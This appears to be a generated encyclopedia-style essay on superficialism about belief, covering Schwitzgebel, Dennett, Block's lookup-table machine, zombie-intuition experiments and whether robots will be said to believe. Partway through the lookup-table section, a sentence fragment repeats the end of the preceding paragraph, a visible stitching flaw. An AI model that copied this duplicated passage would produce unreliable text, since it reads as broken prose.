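# Superficialism about belief, and whether robots will rightly be said to believe and desire

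## What superficialism says about belief

Superficialism about belief is the view in the philosophy of mind that whether something believes a proposition depends entirely on readily observed facts about it, such as how it acts, how it would act and, on some versions, what it feels. Its internal workings matter only insofar as they produce those facts. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, has defended a version of the view since 2002, and in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2026) he applies it to machines. He predicts that people will find it so convenient to say what a robot "believes" that they will stop thinking of the word as a figure of speech.

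Whether people will come to say, and mean, that robots believe and desire things is a separate question from whether they will be right. People may say it without meaning it literally, just as they still say that the sun goes down although astronomy long ago gave them reason not to mean it. A whole society could also be wrong to credit its machines with beliefs, and machines could have beliefs even if everyone declined to say so.

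Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than most speakers do. In everyday English, "I believe that" tends to signal either faith or doubt, as Eric Mandelbaum and Cristina Ballarini point out in their 2025 entry on belief for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In philosophy, a person believes whatever they take to be true, including things too obvious to mention, such as that a mug is on the desk or that they have a head. Nobody thinks about more than a few of these things at once, so most of a person's beliefs persist while they are thinking about something else or sleeping.

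The object of a belief is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out the usual classification, in which believing is one of several attitudes that someone can take towards a proposition. A person can also hope, doubt or desire that it will snow in April. Belief differs from desire in that someone who believes it is snowing when it is not has made a mistake, while someone who merely wants snow on a dry day has not.

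Belief and desire together explain what people do. Mandelbaum and Ballarini explain Sydney's walk to the fridge by saying that she thought there was beer in it and wanted one. Without either the belief or the desire, the walk would need some other explanation. Some philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker, therefore define belief and desire jointly.

### Surface and depth

Schwitzgebel first defines superficialism for properties in general. A superficialist about a property thinks that superficial facts about a thing, meaning some class of readily observed facts, entirely determine whether it has that property. For example, a superficialist about human beauty thinks that the shape and colouring of the body's surface determine whether a person is physically beautiful. A superficialist about cats might accept a robotic cat as a cat if it looked and acted enough like one.

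"Determine" here means that the superficial facts constitute the property, not just that the property varies with them. Suppose that all and only the creatures that behave like believers have sentences of some inner code stored in their heads. A philosopher who thought that the stored sentences *are* the beliefs could accept this and still reject superficialism, taking the behaviour to be only a reliable sign of belief. A superficialist would say that these creatures are believers because of how they are disposed to act and react, and that the stored sentences explain how they manage to do so. In a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel grants that a superficialist can accept stored representations underneath, though he himself bets against them.

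What counts as surface is partly a matter of choice. One can count a cat's heart and kidneys as surface, since a dissection reveals them, and its DNA as depth. A copy of a cat's large-scale structure, organs included, would then be a cat whatever its DNA or ancestry. Schwitzgebel's *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) defines "deep" and "superficial" only relative to a stated class of surface phenomena. So we can infer little about robots from a superficialist's view until they specify what they count as surface.

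### Behaviour, interpretation, experience

Philosophical behaviourists consider only outward behaviour, including speech. This includes potential as well as actual behaviour, so they appeal to dispositions, which are tendencies to act or react in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt is soluble even when it is dry, and similarly, an American who never travels can believe that there is a church in Nice without ever having occasion to show it.

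This version faces two old objections. The first is that someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep water off and want to stay dry. A behaviourist who tries to list the behaviour that goes with the belief must therefore mention other beliefs and desires, which the list was supposed to replace. The second is that people can hide what they believe, like a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and is careful never to show it. The behaviourist can say that he would speak up if the political climate changed, but will soon have to add many more conditions of this sort.

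Schwitzgebel also describes an "intellectualist" version, on which all that matters is whether a person would endorse or utter the proposition. He dislikes it because it is flattering to people. A man who sincerely professes equality but treats women as stupid would count as fully believing in equality. This version is presumably the easiest for a chatbot to satisfy, since its whole output is text.

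Interpretationists start from behaviour too, but they consider it as a whole and ask whether an observer could make systematic sense of the thing as a rational agent. Donald Davidson imagined meeting a being with a completely unfamiliar language and trying to work out what its utterances mean from what it does in its surroundings. To succeed, the interpreter must attribute beliefs and desires that make the utterances intelligible. For Davidson, a believer is a being that could in principle be successfully interpreted in this way. He concluded that creatures without language, including human infants, have no beliefs. A delivery robot that steers round roadworks but never speaks would presumably have none either.

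Daniel Dennett's test does not require language. In *True Believers* (1981) he distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the thing's material constitution and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do. This lets people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if the clock were filled with liquid helium, only the physical stance would help. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. By default, they assume that it believes every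 truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion.

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the full sense, and that it has whatever beliefs the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

This looks far too generous, because one could interpret a lectern as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and its behaviour would fit. Dennett rules the lectern out because the interpretation adds no predictive power. We already knew the lectern would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

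The thermostat is a harder case because the strategy does work on it, if trivially: the device turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett goes along with this description but gives the belief very little content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of boilers, and with different attachments the same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most it believes that some unspecified thing is too much one way or the other. But the device could be given an eye for shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do unchanged, and so the number of rival readings of its inner states. When only one reading is left in practice, though never in principle,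 Dennett is willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He sees no magic moment at which this happens, and he thinks people differ from thermostats enormously, but only in degree.

Dennett concedes that anything so versatile must have a complicated interior, and he even expects some version of the hypothesis that brains use a language-like code to prove correct. He is still a superficialist because he does not require anyone to discover inner representations before attributing belief. On his account, people first find that the intentional strategy works on something, and that success gives them their reason to treat some of its inner states as representations.

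One objection is that the test depends too much on who is watching. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone and so would not need the intentional stance. Dennett answers that they would miss something real. They could predict each motion of a stockbroker's finger as he orders 500 shares of General Motors and still fail to see that countless other motions would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

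Other interpretationists give the observer a larger role. Devin Curry argues in *How Beliefs are like Colors* (2021) that, just as things are coloured only in relation to creatures that see colour, things have beliefs, in the everyday sense, only in a world that contains creatures who attribute them. Curry writes about organisms, but if his account also applies to machines, then what people tend to say about robots is part of what would make robots believers, and the two opening questions are less independent than they seem.

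Schwitzgebel's own version, liberal dispositionalism, includes the widest range of dispositions. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) illustrates them with the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are phenomenal, meaning dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as a jolt of surprise at finding the fridge empty or the words "there's beer in my fridge" passing silently through one's mind. Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter further mental states, for instance to conclude that there is beer in the house. The silent Muscovite is much less of a problem for this version, because he privately feels the disapproval that he hides.

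Schwitzgebel treats the words for states of mind such as conclusions and intentions as placeholders, so that including cognitive dispositions need not bring the interior back into the account. In principle, one could write down everything that connects beliefs, intentions and conclusions with one another, with behaviour and with experience, and then replace each cognitive word with a variable: there are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that *x* and *y* together tend to produce *z*, *z* tends to produce a walk to the fridge, and so on. Philosophers call this procedure Ramsification. The resulting description names only behaviour and experience, leaving brain states and low-level functional architecture below the surface.

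The difference between these versions is large for robots. A behaviourist requires only the right behaviour, and Dennett's test already counts chess computers as believers. For this reason, Schwitzgebel names experience as one of the most important differences between his view and Dennett's, in the comments under another blog post, *Superficialism about Belief* (2020). A robot with no experience would lack a central part of the pattern he has in mind, however well it behaved. He would call it at best an in-between case, which fits only part of the pattern typical of a belief, so that neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is quite right. He coins the term belief* ("belief-star"), which drops any commitment to experience, for what such a robot could still have.

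### Finding plaid dungarees hideous

In the 2026 article, Schwitzgebel uses the example of the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who has it will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revulsion at the sight of a pair, and think less of a friend's taste on seeing the friend in them. The list is too long to finish, but anyone with an ordinary understanding of people can add to it as needed. A person with this belief might even wear plaid dungarees to repel a suitor, and Schwitzgebel counts that disposition too as part of what it is to have the belief. On this view, anyone who has the whole pattern robustly, across a wide variety of situations, thereby has the belief, whatever is going on in their head.

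Each disposition holds only if all else is equal. The believer may well keep quiet, for example, around a sensitive friend who is proud of a new pair. Schwitzgebel discussed this condition at length in 2002. It can explain away some awkward evidence, but not all of it. Suppose there is beer in Joe's fridge. If he offers his guest none because speaking would set off a bomb, or because he is stingy or has blacked out, his silence does not count against his believing that the beer is there. But if he tells the guest there is no beer, and he is not lying, has understood the question and is under no pressure, it is natural to conclude that he does not realise the beer is there.

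The cases differ because Joe would fit the pattern again if the bomb were removed, whereas his sincere denial suggests that he will depart from it elsewhere too. One has to judge how widely the pattern will fail, given this lapse, and how much the circumstances matter. Schwitzgebel offers no rule for these judgements and doubts that anyone could write one. He points out that people manage without a rule for other generalisations, such as that traffic on Los Angeles freeways slows down around five on weekdays. That is a fair reply for Joe, because everyone has good instincts about him. But people have much less practice in judging whether a chatbot that contradicts itself when a user rewords the question shows a local lapse or lacks any stable pattern.

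A believer matches the pattern of dispositions typical of the belief closely enough in the respects that matter in the context. The match is a matter of degree, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief.

Schwitzgebel models his account of belief on personality traits. To be an extravert is to enjoy parties, talk a lot, seek out company and feel livelier when meeting new people. It would be interesting to know what in an extravert's brain produces this pattern, but anyone with exactly the same pattern would be exactly as extraverted, even if something quite different produced it. An extravert doesn't need a big "E" written in an extraversion box, as the 2020 post jokes. Plenty of people are extraverted in some ways and not in others, and no hidden fact settles which they really are. Some states, such as wanting constant attention or loving children, could be classed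 as either narrow traits or broad attitudes, as one would expect if traits and attitudes have the same structure.

The account also covers desire. Schwitzgebel describes a nineteen-year-old neighbour, whom he calls Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck and said he could not afford a four-year college. If Ethan generally lived as though the truck mattered more than the education, then he wanted it more, valued it more, and believed it was more important to have. Much the same dispositions make up the desire, the valuation and the belief.

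### Representationalism

The comparison with traits will not persuade someone who thinks that having a belief is more like having a virus, an internal condition about which outsiders can only make educated guesses. Dennett used that image for the realist view he was arguing with, and it also suits representationalism, superficialism's main rival. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content playing the right role in one's thinking. On a simple version of this view, someone asked whether there is beer in the fridge retrieves from memory a stored item that means "there is beer in the fridge", processes it a little and answers yes. Jerry Fodor took such items to be sentences in an innate language of thought, while others think they are more like maps. Philosophers often talk of a "belief box". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain in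 *Against dispositionalism* (2017) that this image conveys that believing, hoping and desiring are different relations a thinker can have to the same representation, and that it has little to do with where the mind keeps things. They call representationalism "arguably the orthodoxy" in the philosophy of cognitive science, and Schwitzgebel agrees in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that it is probably the dominant model. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also accept his description of his own view as superficial, but they think its superficiality is what is wrong with it, for reasons based on evidence about how minds store and use information. Representationalists can still accept that machines believe. Mandelbaum and Ballarini allow in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that language models, the AI systems trained to produce text, might qualify if their capacities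 to represent are complex enough.

### Which evidence bears on which question

What people will say about robots is an empirical question. Experiments in which people describe robots bear on it directly, as do records of the words that engineers, researchers and journalists already use. Arguments that belief talk is useful are also relevant, because people have a reason to talk in ways they find useful. None of this shows that a robot believes anything, since someone who says that the vacuum cleaner "thinks" the room is clean may be joking or using shorthand.

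Whether speakers would be right to attribute beliefs to robots depends on both what belief is and what robots are like. Philosophers investigate the nature of belief with imagined cases, such as an alien that acts like a person but has nothing like a human brain, and with arguments about why people care what others believe. Tests of AI systems show what the machines are like, but how much they show about belief depends on which theory of belief is correct. If behaviourists are right, a thorough enough behavioural test of a language model would settle what it believes. If Schwitzgebel is right, the same test covers only part of the pattern that makes up belief, and the rest depends on whether the model has experiences. Representationalists will treat the behaviour only as evidence of belief and want to examine what the model stores and how it uses it. Superficialists can also use such studies,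 since they help to predict how a system will act in untested situations. For desire, the closest thing to a behavioural test is an experiment that makes a system choose, preferably one that requires it to sacrifice something for what it chooses.

Whether robots will rightly be said to believe things also depends on what "believe" comes to mean. If enough people say for long enough that robots believe things, the word may come to mean something that is true of robots, even if the robots don't change. Schwitzgebel expects such a shift. A future speaker could then be right to say that a nursing robot believes the pills are in the drawer, while someone who said this about the same robot in today's English would be, on his view, at best half right.

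## Evidence from imagined cases

Behaviour, experience and a brain occur together in people, so we can't tell from everyday examples which of them makes someone a believer. Philosophers therefore imagine beings that have some of these without the others, and ask whether those beings believe anything. Schwitzgebel argues for superficialism in this way, using plaid dungarees as his example throughout.

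Schwitzgebel first imagines an alien that has all the dispositions of someone who believes plaid dungarees are hideous, but whose insides are as different from ours as those dispositions allow. While snooping on our internet, it sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils in horror and exclaims something in its own language. The sentence combines a noun it uses when plaid dungarees are around with an adjective it uses for things that repel it. It would buy a pair only as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them on purpose. Its feelings and inferences also match those of a human who holds that opinion. Schwitzgebel expects most people to say that the alien has this belief.

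He then imagines the reverse case, a being as much like us as possible in its low-level architecture but with no tendency to avoid plaid dungarees, to judge people who wear them or to agree with a friend who calls them hideous. It isn't hiding its opinion or rehearsing a part. He thinks that, insofar as we can imagine such a being, we will say it doesn't find plaid dungarees hideous.

His other cases separate behaviour from experience. A philosophical zombie behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. He expects people to disagree about whether it has beliefs. He expects them to be much more reluctant about a being that says and does all the right things but feels secret delight whenever it sees the dungarees, or experiences only the sound of a trumpet.

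When the experience is present but the behaviour is missing, Schwitzgebel's verdict depends on why. He accepts paralysis as an excuse, and his example is the Weather Watchers, whom the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined in 1994. These creatures are fixed to the ground and have thoughts and feelings about the weather but cannot act on them. He thinks most people will credit them with beliefs. But he expects intuitions to "collapse or diverge" about someone who feels passionately confident of a claim and, for no reason, has no inclination to assert it or act on it.

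He concludes that our judgements about belief follow the pattern of dispositions, as we should expect if belief simply is that pattern. We attribute belief when the whole pattern is robustly present, deny it when the pattern is robustly absent, and hesitate when the case is mixed.

The Weather Watchers count against pure behaviourism, since if they have beliefs, they have them without any disposition to behave. The rest of the argument is weaker than it looks, partly because the verdicts are Schwitzgebel's predictions of what people would say, not survey results. Representationalists can also accept the first two verdicts by saying that the alien has representations in some alien format, and that the being with our architecture has no representation of hideous dungarees that plays the role of a belief. To separate the two theories, we need a being that has all the right dispositions but whose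 internal workings seem wrong for any thinker.

### The machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block describes such a being in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his example, programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour with one party always responding sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. To make the answers convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them.

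This machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He extends the example to a robot whose sense organs, like a digital camera, can register only finitely many different inputs. Such a robot could receive only finitely many sequences of input in a lifetime, and a table could pair each sequence with a movement.

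Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, and he holds that the machine has no mental states. It therefore has no beliefs, although it would talk as if it had them and, in the robot version, act that way too, without error. He imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms from ours, and he thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing the behaviour disqualifies a thing from being a thinker. So one can agree with Schwitzgebel about the alien and with Block about the machine, but only by giving up the view that behaviour alone determines what a thing believes.

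The example counts directly against behaviourism. It also counts against Dennett's interpretationism, because we could predict the table-driven robot from the intentional stance as well as we can predict Aunt Bertha. It is less of a problem for Schwitzgebel's liberal dispositionalism. The machine presumably feels nothing, so he can call it an in-between case at best. But he would have to say the same about a robot that felt nothing and worked out its answers by elaborate reasoning, and the difference that matters to Block is between that robot and the lookup table. Both machines would apparently also have belief\*, which requires no experience.

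An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine, and Block himself calculates how large it would have to be. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes a hundred, the machine needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ recorded conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that a theory of what intelligence *is* has to hold for every case we can coherently describe, whether or not physics allows it. Superficialists can't easily object to this, because Schwitzgebel himself illustrates behaviourism and interpretationism with a believer made of solid balsa wood, and says that only conceptual possibility matters.

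One can still say that in the real world, behaviour this good is a reliable sign of belief. That gives up superficialism, which says that the surface facts constitute belief, but it keeps most of what anyone needs when dealing with actual robots, since none that talks sensibly about everything for an hour will be doing it by pure lookup. Block cautions, however, that most people in a long test would get bored, ramble or stop listening, so a modest table plus some conversational tricks might do as well as they do. He has in mind ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning them into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

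Dennett suggested to Block a different repair, requiring the machine to produce its sensible responses without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This excludes the table, but Block points out that imposing a condition on how the machine works inside concedes his main claim. He also doubts that the condition excludes enough. A computer could in principle run a robot by calculating the path of every particle in your body and moving the robot as you would move. Its workload wouldn't grow exponentially as the conversation went on. Block thinks such a robot would mimic someone doing philosophy without doing any, though he admits he has only sketched an argument for this.

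A superficialist could instead count the broad organisation of a machine's processing as part of the surface, and only the details as depth. The lookup table would then not count as a believer, because it has nothing like separate beliefs that combine to produce new ones. This theory is sensible but hardly superficial, since nobody could tell by watching and talking to a machine whether it met this requirement.

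but hardly a superficial one, since nobody could tell by watching and talking to the machine whether it passed.

The remaining option is to accept that the machine thinks. Some philosophers say this about similar cases. If a best friend turned out to have very odd insides, they would still regard the friend as intelligent. Anyone who accepts this about the machine must also say that a device that only matches strings has opinions on every subject it can discuss. Block tries to make that harder to accept with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We stop admiring Jones when we learn his method. But a superficialist can explain that without looking inside his head, because Jones would play badly against a single opponent. The lookup table has no such weakness within its time limit.

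In a 1983 example, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke put the table outside the body. A human body has a radio link in place of its brain, and a computer on Mars controls it using a stored table of what a typical person would do after any possible history of stimulation. The body looks like a puppet, so the example threatens the same behaviour-based theories as Block's, and it also raises a problem about where the believer is. A superficialist can say that the body would do nothing if someone cut the link, so the dispositions belong to the body and the computer together. That answer works well if a person controls the body, since the beliefs then plausibly belong to the operator. If a table controls it, the answer makes a believer of the body and the table combined, which is the kind of system Block compared to a toaster. It also means that an onlooker can't tell whether a robot is a believer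 or somebody else's puppet without finding out what controls it.

### The forgetful driver

Mixed cases can also involve ordinary people. In his 2008 draft *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. Ben realises at once that he will have to take another route, but he drives towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings. He also forgets to allow extra time, and he asks his wife to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes right past the shop.

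Ben would say that the bridge is closed if anyone asked, but he keeps acting as though it were open. Schwitzgebel calls this an in-between case of believing and compares Ben to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Whether someone can call the computer stable depends on whether they want to play games on it or print a dissertation. Once we have said when it crashes, there is nothing left to find out about whether it is "really" stable. Schwitzgebel thinks superficialism handles such cases naturally, whereas talk of belief boxes suggests that the belief must be either in the box or not.

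Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that representationalists can explain Ben's case better. He may have stored the news about the bridge but fail to retrieve it when he is groggy, so that he drives by habit, or his old belief about the best route may still control his driving. Someone who can recall an old friend's name only from a list of options has a different problem, a fading memory. They argue that calling all of these people partial matches to a pattern ignores what distinguishes them.

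This answers the charge that representationalism can't allow for in-between cases. Schwitzgebel had already granted most of this point in 2008, when he wrote that an internal state may play only part of the role of a belief, and that the problem is the metaphor of boxes. The argument is less effective against superficialism. Ben smacks his forehead when he sees the bridge, while the person with the fading memory hesitates over the list, so the two also differ in their dispositions. A superficialist can welcome an account of storage and retrieval that explains why the dispositions are patchy.

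Moore and Botterill's other, deeper objection develops the old complaint that what people do because of a belief depends on what else they believe and want. Socrates knew that the cup contained hemlock, and drank it. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may get up to catch a train or stay in bed, and on a battlefield may do something else entirely. Most people who believe that Napoleon died on St Helena will never act on that belief, except perhaps to answer a quiz question. Moore and Botterill conclude that most beliefs have no typical pattern of dispositions. They think a belief is a piece of information whose effects depend on the rest of the mind. Defining it by those effects, they say, is like defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various forms of transport.

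Schwitzgebel could reply that the pattern can include conditional dispositions, such as getting up if one has a train to catch and going back to sleep otherwise. The pattern also includes feelings and inferences. For example, Socrates expected to die, and the person under the duvet would be startled to see a clock showing noon.

However, the reply weakens his comparison with personality traits. Unlike extraverts, people who believe that it is 6.30 don't share a recognisable way of behaving. To say what pattern goes with a new belief, we seem to start from what the belief is about and work out what someone with that information would do. Moore and Botterill take this as a sign that the information comes before the pattern. An interpretationist can take it as a sign that we must interpret a person's beliefs and desires all together, as Dennett and Davidson already held. So the objection is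 stronger against the view that each belief has its own pattern than against superficialism in general.

### Does belief require experience?

The zombie case matters for robots because, if a zombie has beliefs, a robot could have them without feeling anything. Behaviourists and Dennett have no reason to deny that possibility, but Schwitzgebel says that a being with no experience is at best an in-between believer.

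His case of secret delight gives that position less support than it seems to. A person who condemns plaid dungarees and inwardly loves them has an experience that conflicts with the belief. We could refuse to call that person a believer and still think a being with no experience either way believes. The trumpet case is closer to what he needs, because the sound of a trumpet doesn't conflict with anything, but few people are likely to have firm intuitions about that case.

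Declan Smithies goes further than Schwitzgebel in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, holding that to believe something is to feel convinced of it, or to be disposed to. A robot without experience would then have no beliefs, and conviction would be enough for belief even without any of the usual behaviour. Smithies imagines Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse, but who isn't anxious about it and doesn't call the police. Schwitzgebel would hesitate to call this a belief. Smithies argues that Karl is plainly irrational, because he has no good evidence and because his conviction doesn't move him to act. Only beliefs have to meet those standards of evidence and action, he says, so Karl's conviction must be a belief.

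Schwitzgebel can answer with his distinction between judging and believing. A judgement is a passing event in which someone sincerely affirms a claim, and a belief is the broader pattern. Karl could then judge irrationally every time the subject comes up without fully believing what he judges. Smithies rejects the distinction because he regards judging as one way of believing. Karl's case can't settle this dispute, because both sides agree about everything he feels and does.

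Experiments might at least show how other people react to zombies. In *Zombie Intuitions* (2021), Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma tested whether the word "zombie" itself influences the reaction. They recruited participants through Google advertisements for a free personality test and kept 247 native English speakers who had little or no training in philosophy and passed their checks. Everyone read about scientists who scan a person and build a molecule-for-molecule copy. The copy behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". The text called the copy a "zombie" for 122 participants and a "duplicate" for the other 125. Participants then rated statements about the copy on a seven-point scale.

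Participants who read "duplicate" tended to agree that the copy was conscious, while those who read "zombie" were neutral on average, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.50). Fischer and Sytsma then looked at the 188 participants who clearly accepted that the copy had the same brain and behaviour as the original. The table gives the percentage of them who denied each statement about the copy's consciousness.

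| Statement about the copy | "Zombie" (93 people) | "Duplicate" (95 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| It would have an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% |

The gap for the last statement could easily be due to chance, and many participants seem not to have understood it. Fischer and Sytsma conclude that associations with film zombies account for up to half of the apparent ease with which people conceive of a philosophical zombie. They add that most lay people can't conceive of one in the relevant sense.

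David Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, finds the result unsurprising. Philosophers define a zombie as lacking consciousness, so the word pushes people towards saying that it isn't conscious. He himself would answer that a zombie duplicate of a person isn't conscious, by definition, and that one described only as a duplicate is. Neither answer bears on whether we can coherently imagine a duplicate without consciousness, which his argument against materialism requires. Keith Frankish (2022) raises the related worry that participants may have imagined a "rich" duplicate, with whatever normally accompanies a human body, when the philosophical example requires a bare physical one.

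These are good objections to the larger conclusion, but the word does affect people's answers, which matters for anyone who relies on quick reactions to such stories. We can learn less about belief from the study. Schwitzgebel cites it when he says that intuitions probably diverge about whether zombies have beliefs, but Fischer and Sytsma asked about consciousness. Their closest statement to one about belief was that the copy "would think and be intelligent", and someone can agree with that while taking the copy to be conscious. To find out whether people think belief requires experience, researchers would have to ask about belief and include only people who accept that the being feels nothing.

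### From imagined beings to robots

Imagined cases change one thing and hold the rest fixed. The alien, the zombie and the robot version of Block's machine all behave exactly as we do. A real robot differs from us in both behaviour and architecture, and we may not know whether it feels anything. Suppose a nursing robot, whose software works like neither a human brain nor a lookup table, reliably goes to the right drawer for the pills but gives conflicting answers when a patient asks where they are. Schwitzgebel's cases suggest that we will hesitate over whether it believes the pills are there, but they don't establish how many conflicting answers it can give before we should stop saying that it does.

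The cases undermine two quick arguments. The first is that a robot can't have beliefs because its insides are unlike ours. Schwitzgebel's alien and Block's Martians both count against this, so a superficialist and a leading critic of behaviourism agree on the point. The second is that a robot must have beliefs if it behaves as though it does. Anyone who shares Block's reaction to the lookup table has to reject this as a claim about what belief is, but can still treat such behaviour as good evidence of belief.

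Intuitions about imagined cases are not very reliable. Block described a robot whose "brain" is an army of people, each doing one small job, and expected readers to agree that it has no mind. William Lycan replied that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's cortex, the molecules bouncing around you would look just as mindless. Block accepts that this changes how the example strikes people, and warns against appealing to an intuition without asking where it comes from. He distrusts the lookup table because it does so little processing. Engineers can investigate whether a particular robot is like the table in that respect, but imagining the robot can't settle the question.

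## What belief talk is for, and the prediction about robots

Schwitzgebel's second argument for superficialism relies less on intuitions about strange beings and starts from why people ask what someone believes. You might want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees because you are choosing her birthday present, or because your new boyfriend wears them and you wonder what she privately thinks of him. In such cases, Schwitzgebel says, we care about what she would do, feel and infer, and about her cognitive architecture only insofar as it supports those things. The useful word is therefore one that tracks what people would do, feel and infer, and on his account "belief" is that word.

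Feelings are on the list because we want to know whether the friend who compliments the boyfriend is privately appalled. This is Schwitzgebel's practical reason for preferring his version of superficialism to behaviourism. But he says that we often care quite a bit more about behaviour than about inner life, and he doesn't strongly object to using the same argument to defend a purely behavioural version.

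An earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2017), uses this kind of argument against the intellectualist version, on which endorsing a claim is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. His example is the claim that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid. He argues that someone fully believes this only if they also live accordingly, because a concept of belief should direct our attention to what matters most.

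To show that architecture doesn't matter to belief, Schwitzgebel imagines that some people, or some aliens who have joined human society, have insides quite unlike ours but act, feel and infer just as we do. We could reserve "belief" for ourselves and coin "schmelief" for them. Your friend Trina would then believe that plaid dungarees are hideous, while your friend Jordan would schmelieve it. Anyone buying presents for both would want a word for what they have in common, so Schwitzgebel supplies "lululief", which covers belief and schmelief alike. You would also need this word for new acquaintances, since you wouldn't know what their insides were like. He expects that we would come to use it for most purposes, and concludes that lululief is what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief" all along.

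The story better supports a conclusion about what we should have meant by "belief" than one about what we did mean. It gives us a reason to want a word like "lululief", but we could want that word and still have been using "belief" for something narrower. Krzysztof Posłajko, for instance, thinks people ordinarily take beliefs to be stored inner states that cause what we do.

### When the insides predict better

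Trina and Jordan are alike by stipulation in everything they would ever do or feel, so the difference in their architecture could never matter to their friends. In real cases we can't assume such a match, because we see only a sample of what a person or robot does and have to guess the rest. Their architecture might turn out to be a better basis for that guess than the behavior we have seen.

Doctors used to recognise consumption by its symptoms, such as coughing and wasting. After Robert Koch identified the bacterium in 1882, they came to define the disease by the infection, which helped them work out how it would spread and how to treat it. We could similarly come to define belief by internal states if those states, in people or robots, predicted behaviour in unfamiliar situations much better than past behaviour did.

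There is some evidence of this kind for language models. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly when a familiar task took an unfamiliar form. In one of their five tasks, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits, and the unfamiliar version replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their most successful method used activations inside the model that earlier research had linked to the steps of the solution. They copied these activations from the model's run on a new question into its runs on questions it had already answered correctly. If those runs then produced the model's answer to the new question, the researchers took this as a sign that it had solved the new question in the usual way, and so correctly.

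On unfamiliar inputs, this method did better than relying on the model's confidence in its answer. It also did better than probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations, when researchers trained the probes without regard to what the activations do. The average improvement was 13.84% on a standard measure of how well a method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

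Huang and colleagues predicted correctness, which differs from belief because a model could consistently give the same wrong answer. The superficialist can also reasonably reply that if we look inside a system to find out what it would do, we still care about what it would do, and the insides are only evidence of that. But the doctors who redefined consumption also cared about what would happen to their patients. If engineers could tell from robots' internals which ones would cope on an unfamiliar ward, hospital staff would have a practical reason to name that internal condition, and might well use the word "knows" for it.

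A related complaint is that superficialism explains too little. In the blog post *Superficialism about Belief*, Schwitzgebel imagines Alyssa saying that Chicago is the capital of California. A representationalist can explain her answer by saying that she stored a representation with that content and retrieved it when asked. A superficialist can say only that she fits the pattern of someone who believes it, a pattern that includes giving that answer.

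Schwitzgebel replies that the representationalist's explanation is better only if it is true, and he compares present-day psychology to astronomy before Newton. Astronomers could predict the path of Mars, but some explained it with crystalline spheres, others with magnetism or vortices of tiny globules. Defining a planet as something that rides in a vortex would have been a mistake. He recommends defining belief superficially until we have the right account of the mind's architecture and know that it is right.

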